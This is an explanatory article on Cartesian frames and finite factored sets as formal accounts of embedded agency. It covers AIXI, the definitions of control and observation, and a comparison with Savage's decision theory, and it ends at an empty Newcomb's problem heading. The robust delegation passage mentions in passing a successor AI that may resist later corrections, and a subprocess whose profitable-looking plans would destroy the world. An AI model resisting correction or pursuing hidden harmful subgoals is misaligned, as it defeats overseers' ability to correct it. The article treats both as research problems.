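# Cartesian frames and finite factored sets as accounts of embedded agency

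## What is the problem with separating an agent from its environment?

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets are mathematical formalisms for describing agents that are part of the world they act on. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021. He starts with a set of possible worlds and treats the line between agent and environment as one of several ways to divide that set, whereas most theories of rational choice start with the agent and environment already separate.

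An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on and reasons about. People are embedded agents, and so is a robot or a program running on a server. A dualistic model leaves this fact out because it treats the agent and its environment as separate from the start, exchanging fixed inputs and outputs. The word "Cartesian" refers to the same separation, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are distinct substances.

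### AIXI, an agent outside the world

The standard example of a dualistic model is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter 2003) builds it from two Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers used to define what is computable. One machine, *p*, is the agent's policy, the complete rule for what it does in each circumstance. The other, *q*, is the environment. Two tapes connect them. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on the first tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the second, and the agent reads the percept before the next cycle starts. A percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

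If the agent lives for *m* cycles and receives rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, its total is *V*(*p*, *q*) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ, and the best agent for a known environment *q* is the policy *p* that makes *V* largest. AIXI extends this ordinary decision theory to an agent that does not know *q*. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each environment's program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so shorter programs count for more. It drops the hypotheses that its percepts contradict and picks the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits the preference for simplicity to Ockham and the refusal to discard any consistent hypothesis to Epicurus. He claims that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. However, AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it.

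AIXI's own computation takes place nowhere in its environment, which is why Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist. When Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in its unknown environment, he means only that two tapes connect the agent's machine to the environment's. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but no event in the environment can overwrite the policy that produces them. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but never supposes that the game is simulating him.

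### What goes wrong for a real agent

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins its survey of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agents with a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, he can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about himself. A second character, Emmy, acts in the real world. She can't treat it as a function of this kind or hold every possible world in her head, and she has to think about herself.

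Emmy is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her. A hardware fault, another person, or Emmy herself can change how she reasons. She has no equivalent of AIXI's private work tape.

Emmy is also smaller than the world that contains her. AIXI relies on Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a list of complete hypotheses and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis. AIXI avoids this problem only because Hutter makes it more powerful than the environments it models, which are computable while AIXI is not. A real agent is less powerful than its environment.

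A world larger than the agent can contain other agents that predict it, and even copies of it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection because it assumes that the players' choices are independent. But the copies run the same code on the same information, so they will make the same choice. This makes it unclear where one copy's output channel ends. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, Emmy may control one robot or two, depending on where one draws the boundary around her. A dualistic model fixes that boundary in advance, so the question of where to draw it cannot arise within the model.

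*Embedded Agency* sorts the resulting difficulties into four areas, which overlap a good deal and which Garrabrant's formalisms reach very unevenly.

In this setting, decision theory is the problem of comparing actions when the agent's choice is one more fact about the world. The survey's example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five, it cannot calculate the expected value of taking the ten by ordinary conditional probability without dividing by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do worse. Suppose it takes the five whenever it finds a proof that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing. If it found such a proof, it would take the five. The claim that taking the ten yields nothing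 would then be true only because the agent does not take the ten, and a false premise implies anything. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement is true if provable, one can prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the five.

The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can model a world that does not fit inside it. One example is an ontological crisis, the survey's name for what happens when an agent improves its model of the world and discovers that the terms someone used to specify its goal match nothing in the new model.

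Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds or becomes a more intelligent successor and wants its goals to survive the change. For instance, the designer would like the successor to accept later corrections, but the successor may have reason to resist them.

Subsystem alignment raises the same worry about an agent's own parts. An agent that wants to save the world might start a subprocess whose only aim is to make money, and the subprocess might suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world.

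### Repairing AIXI from the inside

One response is to keep Hutter's framework but have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that explain both. They test it on a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action as its next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the true percepts falls towards zero as the sequence grows. This failure is narrow. An adversary has to choose those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. They also show that the agent can learn any deterministic computable environment if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to one.

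*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they have to predict their own behaviour. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such an agent takes its own inclination to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, and it cooperates.

These are advances on the problem of self-reference, but both still treat the history as an alternating series of actions and percepts, with the same two channels as in Hutter's model. Although such an agent can be uncertain about what it will output, it has no way to be uncertain about what counts as an output.

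### Worlds, properties and partitions

One example is enough to introduce the few terms Garrabrant's alternative needs. An agent either carries an umbrella or does not, and the weather is either rainy or sunny (Garrabrant 2020, slides for the talk *Cartesian Frames*).

A possible world is one complete way things could go, at whatever level of detail the model uses. Here the set *W* of possible worlds has four members: umbrella and rain (*ur*), umbrella and sun (*us*), no umbrella and rain (*nr*), and no umbrella and sun (*ns*). The model omits the umbrella's colour, so two situations that differ only in colour count as the same world.

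A property is the set of worlds in which it holds. "It rains" is the set {*ur*, *nr*}, and "the agent has an umbrella" is {*ur*, *us*}. This definition does not distinguish facts about the agent from facts about the weather, since both are subsets of *W*.

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that together cover it. One can read it as a question with exactly one answer in each world, or as a variable whose values are the parts. The question "What is the weather?" splits *W* into {*ur*, *nr*} and {*us*, *ns*}. "Is there an umbrella?" splits it into {*ur*, *us*} and {*nr*, *ns*}. A less familiar question, "Does the umbrella's presence or absence suit the weather?", splits it into {*ur*, *ns*} and {*us*, *nr*}. In set theory, all three partitions are equally good. A person would say that the agent settles whether there is an umbrella and the environment settles the weather, but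 nothing in the set of four worlds marks that division. The division is a carving, which is a decision about which differences between worlds to credit to the agent and which to the environment.

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third if this holds once the third is known. Suppose the example also includes morning clouds. Half of all mornings are cloudy, rain follows half of the cloudy mornings and none of the clear ones, and the agent takes the umbrella exactly when the morning is cloudy and a coin lands heads. The overall chance of rain is one in four. Someone who sees the agent with an umbrella should raise their estimate to one in two, because the umbrella is a sign of clouds. But if they have already seen the clouds, the umbrella tells them nothing more about rain. Umbrella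 and rain are therefore dependent, but conditionally independent given the clouds, which are said to screen off the umbrella from the rain.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. If clouds lead people to expect rain and carry umbrellas, for example, one arrow runs from clouds to rain and another from clouds to umbrella. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how such graphs constrain the statistics of their variables, and how to infer the direction of some of the arrows from patterns of conditional independence in data. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, calls this a deep advance in the understanding of time, but objects that somebody has to supply the list of variables before the method can begin. The method takes that list as given, so a doctor who has misidentified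 a symptom will reason from a bad list.

### What the two formalisms set out to derive

The objection to Pearl resembles the objection to AIXI, in which Hutter fixes in advance which symbols are inputs, which are outputs and what order they come in. With Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, Garrabrant aims to derive inputs, outputs and time from something more basic.

He replaces outputs with what the slides call "controllables", the properties of the world that an agent can both bring about and prevent, whatever the environment does. He does this because it is often unclear what an agent's output is. When someone speaks, the output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. The speaker controls both, so this approach doesn't require choosing between them. He replaces inputs with "observables", the properties that an agent can make its choice depend on. Both controllables and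 observables can be derived from a Cartesian frame, a table that lists the agent's options against the environment's and shows which world results from each pair. Time is harder to recover from such a table, and factored sets mainly address that problem.

Garrabrant traces Cartesian frames to Hutter's model of the agent, Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. He describes the project as applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's. The objects are tables of two players' strategies. With this reasoning, he tries to infer facts that such a table does not show, such as who moved first and what each player knew at the time. Like Hutter, he wants a general theory of agents, and in the talk *Finite Factored Sets* he says he wants one that covers embedded agents in order to help make advanced AI safe.

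Garrabrant published the original posts on Cartesian frames on the AI Alignment Forum in October and November 2020, and finite factored sets followed in May 2021. Two formal papers came out in September 2021. *Cartesian Frames*, by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), presents part of the earlier formalism to philosophers as a tool for thinking about the acts open to an agent. The other is Garrabrant's paper on temporal inference. By then he preferred the newer approach, and he writes in that paper that factored sets keep many of the benefits of Cartesian frames and capture a meaningful notion of time, which Cartesian frames mostly did not.

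## How does a Cartesian frame divide a world into agent and environment?

A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds has three parts: a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a function · that takes one option from each set and returns a world in *W*. In symbols, the frame is *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). If the agent takes option *a* in environment *e*, the resulting world is *a* · *e*.

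When both sets are finite, the frame fits in a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment and a world in each cell. Suppose the agent has to decide about the umbrella without knowing the weather. Its options are umbrella (*u*) and no umbrella (*n*), and the environment's are rain (*r*) and sun (*s*). Garrabrant calls this frame *C*₁:

| *C*₁ | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|
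| *u* | *ur* | *us* |
| *n* | *nr* | *ns* |

Hutter's model of AIXI would also fit in a Cartesian frame, with the policies *p* as rows, the environment programs *q* as columns, and the histories of actions and percepts that each pair produces as cells. A frame therefore separates the agent from the environment, as Hutter's model does, but the same set of worlds can have many different frames.

### What the rows and columns stand for

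Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, describes the members of *A* as possible ways for the agent to be, rather than calling them actions or outputs. A row can stand for holding an umbrella or for a policy that covers a whole lifetime. The matrix does not show which limb movements bring the result about, and it does not require the agent to be one object that persists over time.

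Each column assigns a world to every agent option, so it specifies what would happen under each option, not just a state such as the weather. Garrabrant therefore interprets *E* as the agent's uncertainty about how the world depends on its own behaviour.

A frame resembles the normal form of a game, the table game theorists use to show strategies and payoffs, but its cells contain worlds instead of payoffs, and it includes no preferences or probabilities. It records what the agent could do, but not what it will or ought to do. The agent's ability to choose freely among the rows is a starting assumption, which Garrabrant and colleagues connect with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Mathematicians already studied the same objects under the name of Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them because he reads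 them as descriptions of agency.

### Many frames on the same four worlds

Swapping the rows and columns of *C*₁ gives another frame over the same worlds, called its dual, in which rain and sun are the agent's options and the umbrella is part of the environment. The definition allows this, though few people would call the weather an agent. Every frame has a dual, so any concept defined for agents has a counterpart for environments.

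The four worlds can be arranged in a two-by-two matrix in six ways, using each world once and ignoring the order of the rows and of the columns. Each matrix gives a different division into agent and environment. *C*₁ and its dual are two of the six. A third has rows (*ur*, *ns*) and (*nr*, *us*), with rain and sun as the columns. Its agent can decide whether the umbrella suits the weather but not whether there is an umbrella.

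The matrix does not have to be square. *C*₄ represents a powerless bystander and has one row and four columns, which lead to *ur*, *nr*, *us* and *ns*. The environment determines both the weather and whether the umbrella is carried. *C*₅ is the dual of *C*₄, with four rows and one column. Its agent combines the umbrella carrier of *C*₁ with the weather, so the environment determines nothing.

In *C*₂ the agent can respond to the weather. It still has the options *u* and *n*, but it can also choose to carry the umbrella exactly when it rains (*u*↔*r*) or exactly when the sun shines (*u*↔*s*).

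| *C*₂ | *r* | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | *ur* | *us* |
| *n* | *nr* | *ns* |
| *u*↔*r* | *ur* | *ns* |
| *u*↔*s* | *nr* | *us* |

The matrix is the same under two readings, and Garrabrant gives neither priority. The first, which is natural, treats *u* and *n* as the agent's real actions and the new rows as policies built out of them. The second starts from *u*↔*r* ("match the rain") and *u*↔*s* ("match the sun"). Under this reading *u* is the complicated policy, because always having an umbrella means matching the rain when it rains and matching the sun when it shines.

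*C*₂ has eight cells but only four worlds, so each world appears twice. Someone who learns that the actual world is *ur* cannot tell whether the agent would have carried the umbrella in any weather or only in rain. In *C*₁, the world determines both the row and the column. The definitions of control and observation depend on the repetitions in *C*₂.

### What an agent can control

A property *S* is a set of worlds, as before. It is ensurable in a frame if some option of the agent leads to a world in *S* whatever the environment:

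Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : there is an *a* in *A* such that, for all *e* in *E*, *a* · *e* is in *S*}.

In the matrix, this means that at least one row lies entirely inside *S*. A property is preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside it:

Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : there is an *a* in *A* such that, for all *e* in *E*, *a* · *e* is not in *S*}.

A property is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable, so Ctrl(*C*) is the intersection of Ensure(*C*) and Prevent(*C*). The agent needs one row that guarantees the property and another that rules it out.

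In *C*₁, the row *u* lies inside {*ur*, *us*} and the row *n* lies outside it, so the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. By taking the umbrella, it can also ensure {*ur*, *us*, *nr*}, which means having an umbrella or getting rain. But it cannot prevent this property, because it might rain even if the agent leaves the umbrella at home. An agent that can ensure something can ensure anything that logically follows from it. The same is not true of control, because a weaker property is harder to prevent.

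The agent in *C*₂ can bring about or prevent, and so controls, four properties: having an umbrella, lacking one, {*ur*, *ns*} (the umbrella choice suits the weather), and its opposite {*nr*, *us*}. It controls the last two by adapting to the weather, which it cannot influence.

The single row of *C*₄ contains every world, so the bystander can ensure only *W*, which is certain, and prevent only the empty set, which is impossible, and therefore controls nothing. In *C*₅, each row contains one world and the agent can choose any world, so it controls every property except *W* and the empty set.

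### What an agent can observe

The definition of observation does not mention senses or signals. An agent can observe whether *S* holds if it can make its choice depend on *S* in every possible way. For any two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, it must have a third option *a* that copies *a*₀ where *S* holds and *a*₁ where it does not. More exactly, *S* belongs to Obs(*C*) if for all *a*₀ and *a*₁ in *A* there is an *a* in *A* such that, for every *e* in *E*:

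- if *a* · *e* is in *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*;
- if *a* · *e* is not in *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*.

The third option may be the same as one of the first two. Whether *S* holds depends on the world that *a* itself produces, and this matters for the theorem below.

In *C*₂, let *a*₀ be *u*, *a*₁ be *n*, and *S* be rain. The agent needs an option that gives *ur* in the rain and *ns* in the sun, and *u*↔*r* does this. For every other pair of rows, the matrix also has a suitable row, so the agent can observe the weather. In *C*₁, the agent cannot observe the weather because the matrix has no row (*ur*, *ns*).

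Garrabrant's slides also explain this by splitting the umbrella problem into two smaller frames, one for an agent that is certain of rain and one for an agent that is certain of sun. Each agent can take the umbrella or leave it. A single agent that chooses independently for each case has four combinations of choices, and these are exactly the rows of *C*₂. *C*₁ has only two of the four, since its agent has to do the same thing in both cases. If one ignores duplicate rows and columns, a property is observable exactly when the frame splits in this way into a part where the property is certain and a part where it is impossible.

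An agent that lacks even one of the required conditional policies does not observe the weather in Garrabrant's sense. Deleting the row *u*↔*s* from *C*₂ leaves an agent that can still take an umbrella always, never, or only in the rain, so its behaviour can depend on the weather. But it no longer observes the weather, because it cannot follow *n* in the rain and *u* in the sun.

If an agent can observe *S* and can observe *T*, it can also observe "not *S*", "*S* or *T*" and "*S* and *T*", because it can nest one conditional policy inside another. Cartesian frames count the logical consequences of an observation as observations too, whereas most models of agents separate sensory data from what the agent could infer from them.

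The table gives all four kinds of property for the four frames. *W* has sixteen subsets in total, including the empty set.

| Frame | Ensurable | Preventable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C*₁, blind choice | 7: every set containing {*ur*, *us*} or {*nr*, *ns*} | 7: every subset of {*ur*, *us*} or {*nr*, *ns*} | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*} | the empty set, *W* |
| *C*₂, informed choice | 9: every set containing {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, {*ur*, *ns*} or {*nr*, *us*} | 9: every subset of one of those four pairs | those four pairs | the empty set, {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*}, *W* |
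| *C*₄, bystander | *W* | the empty set | none | all 16 |
| *C*₅, agent and weather together | 15: every set except the empty one | 15: every set except *W* | 14: every set except the empty one and *W* | the empty set, *W* |

The four worlds form six pairs. In *C*₂, the agent controls four of these pairs and observes the other two, rain and sun.

If rows are added to a matrix, the agent can still ensure and prevent everything it could before, but it may be able to observe less or more. An agent whose only option is *u* observes everything, since any conditional policy built from *u* and *u* is just *u*. Adding *n* produces *C*₁, where the agent observes nothing except what is certain or impossible. Adding the two conditional rows then produces *C*₂, where the agent can observe the weather. Removing columns never takes away anything the agent could control or observe.

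### An agent with choices but no control

*C*₃ is *C*₂ with a third environment, in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. This adds a fifth world, *m*, to the set of worlds and a column to the matrix in which every cell is *m*.

| *C*₃ | *r* | *s* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| *n* | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| *u*↔*r* | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| *u*↔*s* | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

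Every row now contains *m*, so any property the agent can ensure must include *m*, and any property it can prevent must exclude *m*. No property can both include and exclude *m*, so the agent controls no property, even though it makes the same choices as the agent in *C*₂ whenever it exists.

The agent can still ensure {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, the property that it has an umbrella unless a meteor strikes, by choosing *u*. Garrabrant considers treating ensurable properties as the agent's outputs, which would avoid the odd result that an agent has no outputs if it might never have existed. He still emphasizes controllable properties because they behave better elsewhere in the theory. He also defines an operation that restricts a frame to certain environments. Assuming no meteor deletes the third column, which leaves the matrix of *C*₂ and restores the agent's control.

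The agent in *C*₃ can observe the weather, as before. According to the definition, it can also observe whether the meteor strikes, even though it does not exist in the world where that happens. All four options have the same result in column *m*, so they all satisfy any conditional policy there.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

The table contains no property that an agent can both control and observe. Garrabrant proves that this holds for every frame with at least one environment.

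Suppose *S* were both controllable and observable, and pick any environment *e*. Since the agent can prevent *S*, it has an option *a*₀ with *a*₀ · *e* not in *S*. Since it can ensure *S*, it has an option *a*₁ with *a*₁ · *e* in *S*. Since it can observe *S*, it has an option *a* that copies *a*₀ where *S* holds and *a*₁ where it does not. If *a* · *e* is in *S*, then it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is not in *S*. If *a* · *e* is not in *S*, then it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is in *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so no property is both controllable and observable.

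Let *S* be "the agent has an umbrella", and suppose the agent tries to condition on *S* with the policy "if I have an umbrella, leave it at home, and if I don't, take it". This policy contradicts itself, much like the sentence "this sentence is false", so no additional row could implement it. By contrast, an agent that cannot observe the rain in *C*₁ only lacks some options.

The proof uses only one column, so it gives a stronger result. If *S* is observable, every column must lie entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it, since a column with worlds of both kinds would lead to the same contradiction. This means the environment alone determines whether an observable property holds. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because in *C*₁ the environment alone determines the weather and the agent still cannot observe it.

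It also follows that any property an agent can both observe and ensure is inevitable. An ensurable property contains a whole row, so every column has at least one world in the property. If the property is also observable, every column must lie entirely inside it, so no other outcome is possible. The theorem about control, however, holds only if there is at least one environment. If the agent has options but the frame has no columns, every claim about "all environments" is trivially true, so every property is both controllable and observable.

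### Input and output depend on the carving

These results seem wrong at the extremes. The agent of *C*₅ can produce any world but observes nothing, though one might expect an all-powerful agent to be all-knowing. The bystander of *C*₄ is powerless but observes everything, and a stone lying in the street would fit *C*₄ as well as a person watching from a window.

Garrabrant answers that the theory is about choices, so the closest thing it has to an input is something the agent can condition its choices on. The bystander has only one option, so it trivially meets every requirement for a conditional policy. The agent of *C*₅ has so many options that it could falsify whatever it tried to condition on. This notion of observation is coherent, but it differs from the everyday one. It does not require any information to reach the agent, and looking out of the window counts as an observation only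 if it gives the agent new policies.

A similar trade-off appears in a theory that keeps fixed channels between agent and environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to show that an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes equals the environment's capacity to influence it. The paper also shows that this capacity can conflict with the agent's own influence.

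In Garrabrant's theory, whether something counts as an input, an output or neither depends on how the frame divides the world into agent and environment. Rain is the same set of worlds, {*ur*, *nr*}, in all these frames, but it is observable in *C*₂ and *C*₄, controllable in *C*₅ and in the dual of *C*₁, and neither in *C*₁. The umbrella is controllable in *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₅, but observable in *C*₄, where the agent is a bystander.

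Once someone has chosen a carving, though, the matrix can reveal things they never wrote into it. Garrabrant's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. In his version, the proposer either offers an even split of 6 each or keeps 9 and offers 3. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The responder has four policies: accept any offer, reject any offer, accept only the 6, or accept only the 3. If each world specifies the offer and the reply, the responder's matrix is *C*₂ with the offer in place of the weather and acceptance in place of the umbrella.

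If the names are deleted, the responder can still observe a property that the proposer controls, but in the dual frame the proposer cannot observe the reply. We can therefore infer from the pattern of repeated worlds alone that the responder knew the offer when choosing. If the responder had to answer without hearing the offer, the matrix would have the form of *C*₁, and we could not tell from it who moved first.

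This suggests a direction of time, in which what an agent observes comes before what it controls. A single frame represents only one such division between before and after. If a frame's options cover everything an agent might do in a calendar year, its observables are the facts the agent can condition on from the first day, which don't include what it learns in March. To represent later learning, Garrabrant has to construct further frames in which the agent's earlier choices are part of the environment.

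## How does a Cartesian frame differ from Savage's decision matrix?

Decision theorists also use tables with a person's options as rows and the possible circumstances as columns. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) gives the classic theory of such tables. Every row of a Cartesian frame is an act in Savage's sense, but he and Garrabrant set different requirements for the rows and put different things in the cells.

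### Savage's states, consequences and acts

In Savage's example, a man is finishing an omelette that his wife began. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The state of the world is the condition of the sixth egg. In general, a state describes everything about the world that is relevant to the decision, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding.

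| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| break into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Each row of Savage's matrix is an act, which he defines as a function from states to consequences. He therefore counts two acts as one if they have the same consequence in every state.

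He then assumes that the person has preferences between acts and states seven postulates that these preferences should satisfy. The first is that the person can rank all acts in a single order, with ties allowed. Another formalizes what he calls the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, should buy it without waiting for the result. From the postulates, Savage derives a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence. The person prefers the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

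Jeffrey's acts, by contrast, are propositions. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is the set {*ur*, *us*}, the same kind of object as rain, {*ur*, *nr*}. Savage's act is the function that assigns *ur* to rain and *us* to sun. Skyrms (1990) connects the two approaches by treating acts and states as two partitions of one space of possibilities. This works for *C*₁, where the agent chooses without knowing the weather, because its rows divide the four worlds into {*ur*, *us*} and {*nr*, *ns*}. It does not work for *C*₂, where the agent can respond to the weather, because the rows *u* and *u*↔*r* both contain *ur*. Treating the four options as mutually exclusive propositions would require worlds that also record the agent's policy. Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, combines the two accounts by keeping Savage's distinction between acts, states and outcomes while treating all three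 as propositions.

### What a frame drops and what it adds

If we treat a frame's environments as Savage's states and its worlds as his consequences, each row of the frame is one of his acts. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe a frame as a generalized decision matrix.

A Cartesian frame can have duplicate rows. For example, if the worlds record only the umbrella and the weather, picking up the umbrella with the left hand and picking it up with the right hand give identical rows. Garrabrant and colleagues delete such duplicates, as Savage does, and they also delete duplicate columns. Two frames are "biextensionally equivalent" if they are the same after these deletions, apart from the names of the rows and columns. Equivalent frames are mostly interchangeable in the theory.

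Savage's postulates cover far more acts than the person can perform. The cook has three, but the postulates apply to all 36 functions from the two states to the six consequences. One of them destroys the five good eggs when the sixth is good, and the cook has to rank it along with the rest. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, objects that theories like Savage's get unique probabilities only by making implausible assumptions about the range of prospects a person can compare.

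A frame lists only the agent's options, with no ranking or probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability to later work and expect utility to be easier to add.

A frame's cells also differ from Savage's in that they contain worlds, while his contain consequences, which he says one could call states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. Savage's events are sets of columns, so no act can change whether an event occurs. In a frame, properties are sets of worlds, so one can ask whether the agent controls any given property, including the weather.

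Savage's tables have no counterpart to the dual of a frame, because the person has preferences between acts and assigns probabilities to states.

Garrabrant and colleagues also define maps from one frame to another, called morphisms. They give the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway, where the numbers show how much she likes each result:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
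| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that she values at 6 in any weather, which adds a third row (6, 6, 6). A morphism from the first frame, (*A*, *E*, ·), to the second, (*B*, *F*, ⋆), consists of two functions. The function *g* sends each option in *A* to an option in *B*, and *h* sends each environment in *F* back to an environment in *E*. They must satisfy

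*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* for every *a* in *A* and *f* in *F*.

In other words, the first agent facing the translated environment must get the same result as the second agent taking the translated option. Here, *g* sends each of the two old roads to itself, and *h* sends each kind of weather to itself. For example, the seaside road in the sun gives 7 in both frames. No morphism goes in the other direction, because the country road would have to correspond to a row containing only sixes, and the first table has no such row. Morphisms can therefore show that one agent has options that another lacks, even though the frames contain no preferences.

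### Observation as splicing

Savage also describes observation without mentioning time. Suppose a person will choose between acts *f* and *g* after learning whether an event *B* has occurred. Savage replaces this with an immediate choice among four acts: *f* in every state, *g* in every state, *f* if *B* occurs and *g* otherwise, and *g* if *B* occurs and *f* otherwise. If *f* is *u*, *g* is *n* and *B* is rain, these four acts are the rows of *C*₂.

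This is close to Garrabrant's definition of observation, and under one condition the two agree exactly. The condition is that each world records the state, so no world appears in more than one column. Let *B* be a set of columns and let *S* be the set of worlds that record a state in *B*. Then *a* · *e* is in *S* exactly when *e* is in *B*, whichever option *a* the agent takes. Garrabrant's definition therefore says that the agent observes *S* if, for any two rows *a*₀ and *a*₁, there is a row *a* such that:

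- *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e* for every *e* in *B*;
- *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e* for every *e* outside *B*.

The row *a* is *a*₀ spliced with *a*₁ on *B*. So the agent observes the event exactly when splicing any two of its rows on *B* gives a row it already has. In other words, the set of rows is closed under splicing on *B*.

Each world in *C*₁ and *C*₂ specifies the weather, so the result applies to both. *C*₁ lacks the row (*ur*, *ns*), the splice that follows *u* when it rains and *n* otherwise. *C*₂ contains every splice, because its two columns have two different worlds each, which allows only four possible rows, and *C*₂ has all four.

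The omelette table also meets the condition, because its six consequences are all different. Splicing the first act with the third on "the egg is good" gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash. The cook would like this act but cannot perform it without knowing the egg's condition in advance. Breaking the egg into a saucer lets the cook observe its condition and make the same omelettes, but leaves a saucer to wash.

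A person who could perform every function in Savage's theory could observe every event. Savage requires only that the person can rank these functions, and the person's list of available acts can be much shorter.

### Small worlds

Taken literally, Savage's theory requires a person to make one decision that covers every contingency for the rest of their life. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that people cannot even plan a picnic this way. In practice, they use what he calls a small world, which ignores some of the distinctions between states. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is a single state if the small world contains only that egg. In a world of a dozen eggs, the same description covers 2¹¹ (2,048) states, since each of the other eleven may be good or rotten.

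Consequences become less definite too. Owning a convertible seems like a definite consequence of buying one, but its value depends on whether the owner can take a long holiday somewhere warm, among other things. Savage concludes that the consequences in a small world are really acts in the grand world, with uncertain consequences of their own. How can we know that the best act in the small world is also the best in the grand world?

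A simple bet shows how the two can differ. Suppose someone thinks rain and sun are equally likely and can bet on either, with an umbrella as the prize. The umbrella is worth 3 to them in the rain and 1 in the sun, and losing is worth nothing. Betting on rain has an expected utility of ½ × 3 = 1.5, and betting on sun has an expected utility of ½ × 1 = 0.5. But if the table has only one consequence for winning, "win an umbrella", with an average value of 2, both bets appear to be worth 1. An observer who assumed the prize had a fixed value and inferred the person's beliefs from their preferences would conclude that they gave rain a probability of ¾.

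Savage constructs an example with infinitely many states in which the small world satisfies all seven postulates but produces the wrong probabilities. He thinks people are unlikely to be misled in this way, but he cannot find a practical test for whether a small world has this problem, and he considers this a reason for caution.

According to Joyce, Savage's formula is certain to be right only if the outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. He prefers Jeffrey's formula, in which the desirability of a proposition *X* is

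des(*X*) = Σ prob(*E*ᵢ | *X*) × des(*X* and *E*ᵢ),

where the *E*ᵢ are any set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case. This gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities, a property Joyce calls partition invariance. For the bet on rain, it combines the desirability of winning an umbrella when it rains with that of losing when it does not, and gives 1.5.

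Garrabrant and colleagues also credit Joyce with addressing the problem by refining the description of a decision. In the example, replacing "win an umbrella" with "win an umbrella in the rain" and "win an umbrella in the sun" lets Savage's formula give the right answer. But the value of an umbrella in the rain may depend on how far its owner has to walk, so the description may need further refinement.

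They hope frames will help because one can move a whole frame between coarser and finer descriptions, and relate those descriptions to the smaller agents that make up a larger agent, such as the departments of a company. But a frame has no probabilities or utilities, so one cannot use it to tell which act is best in the small world, let alone whether that act remains best in the larger one.

### Two frames for Newcomb's problem

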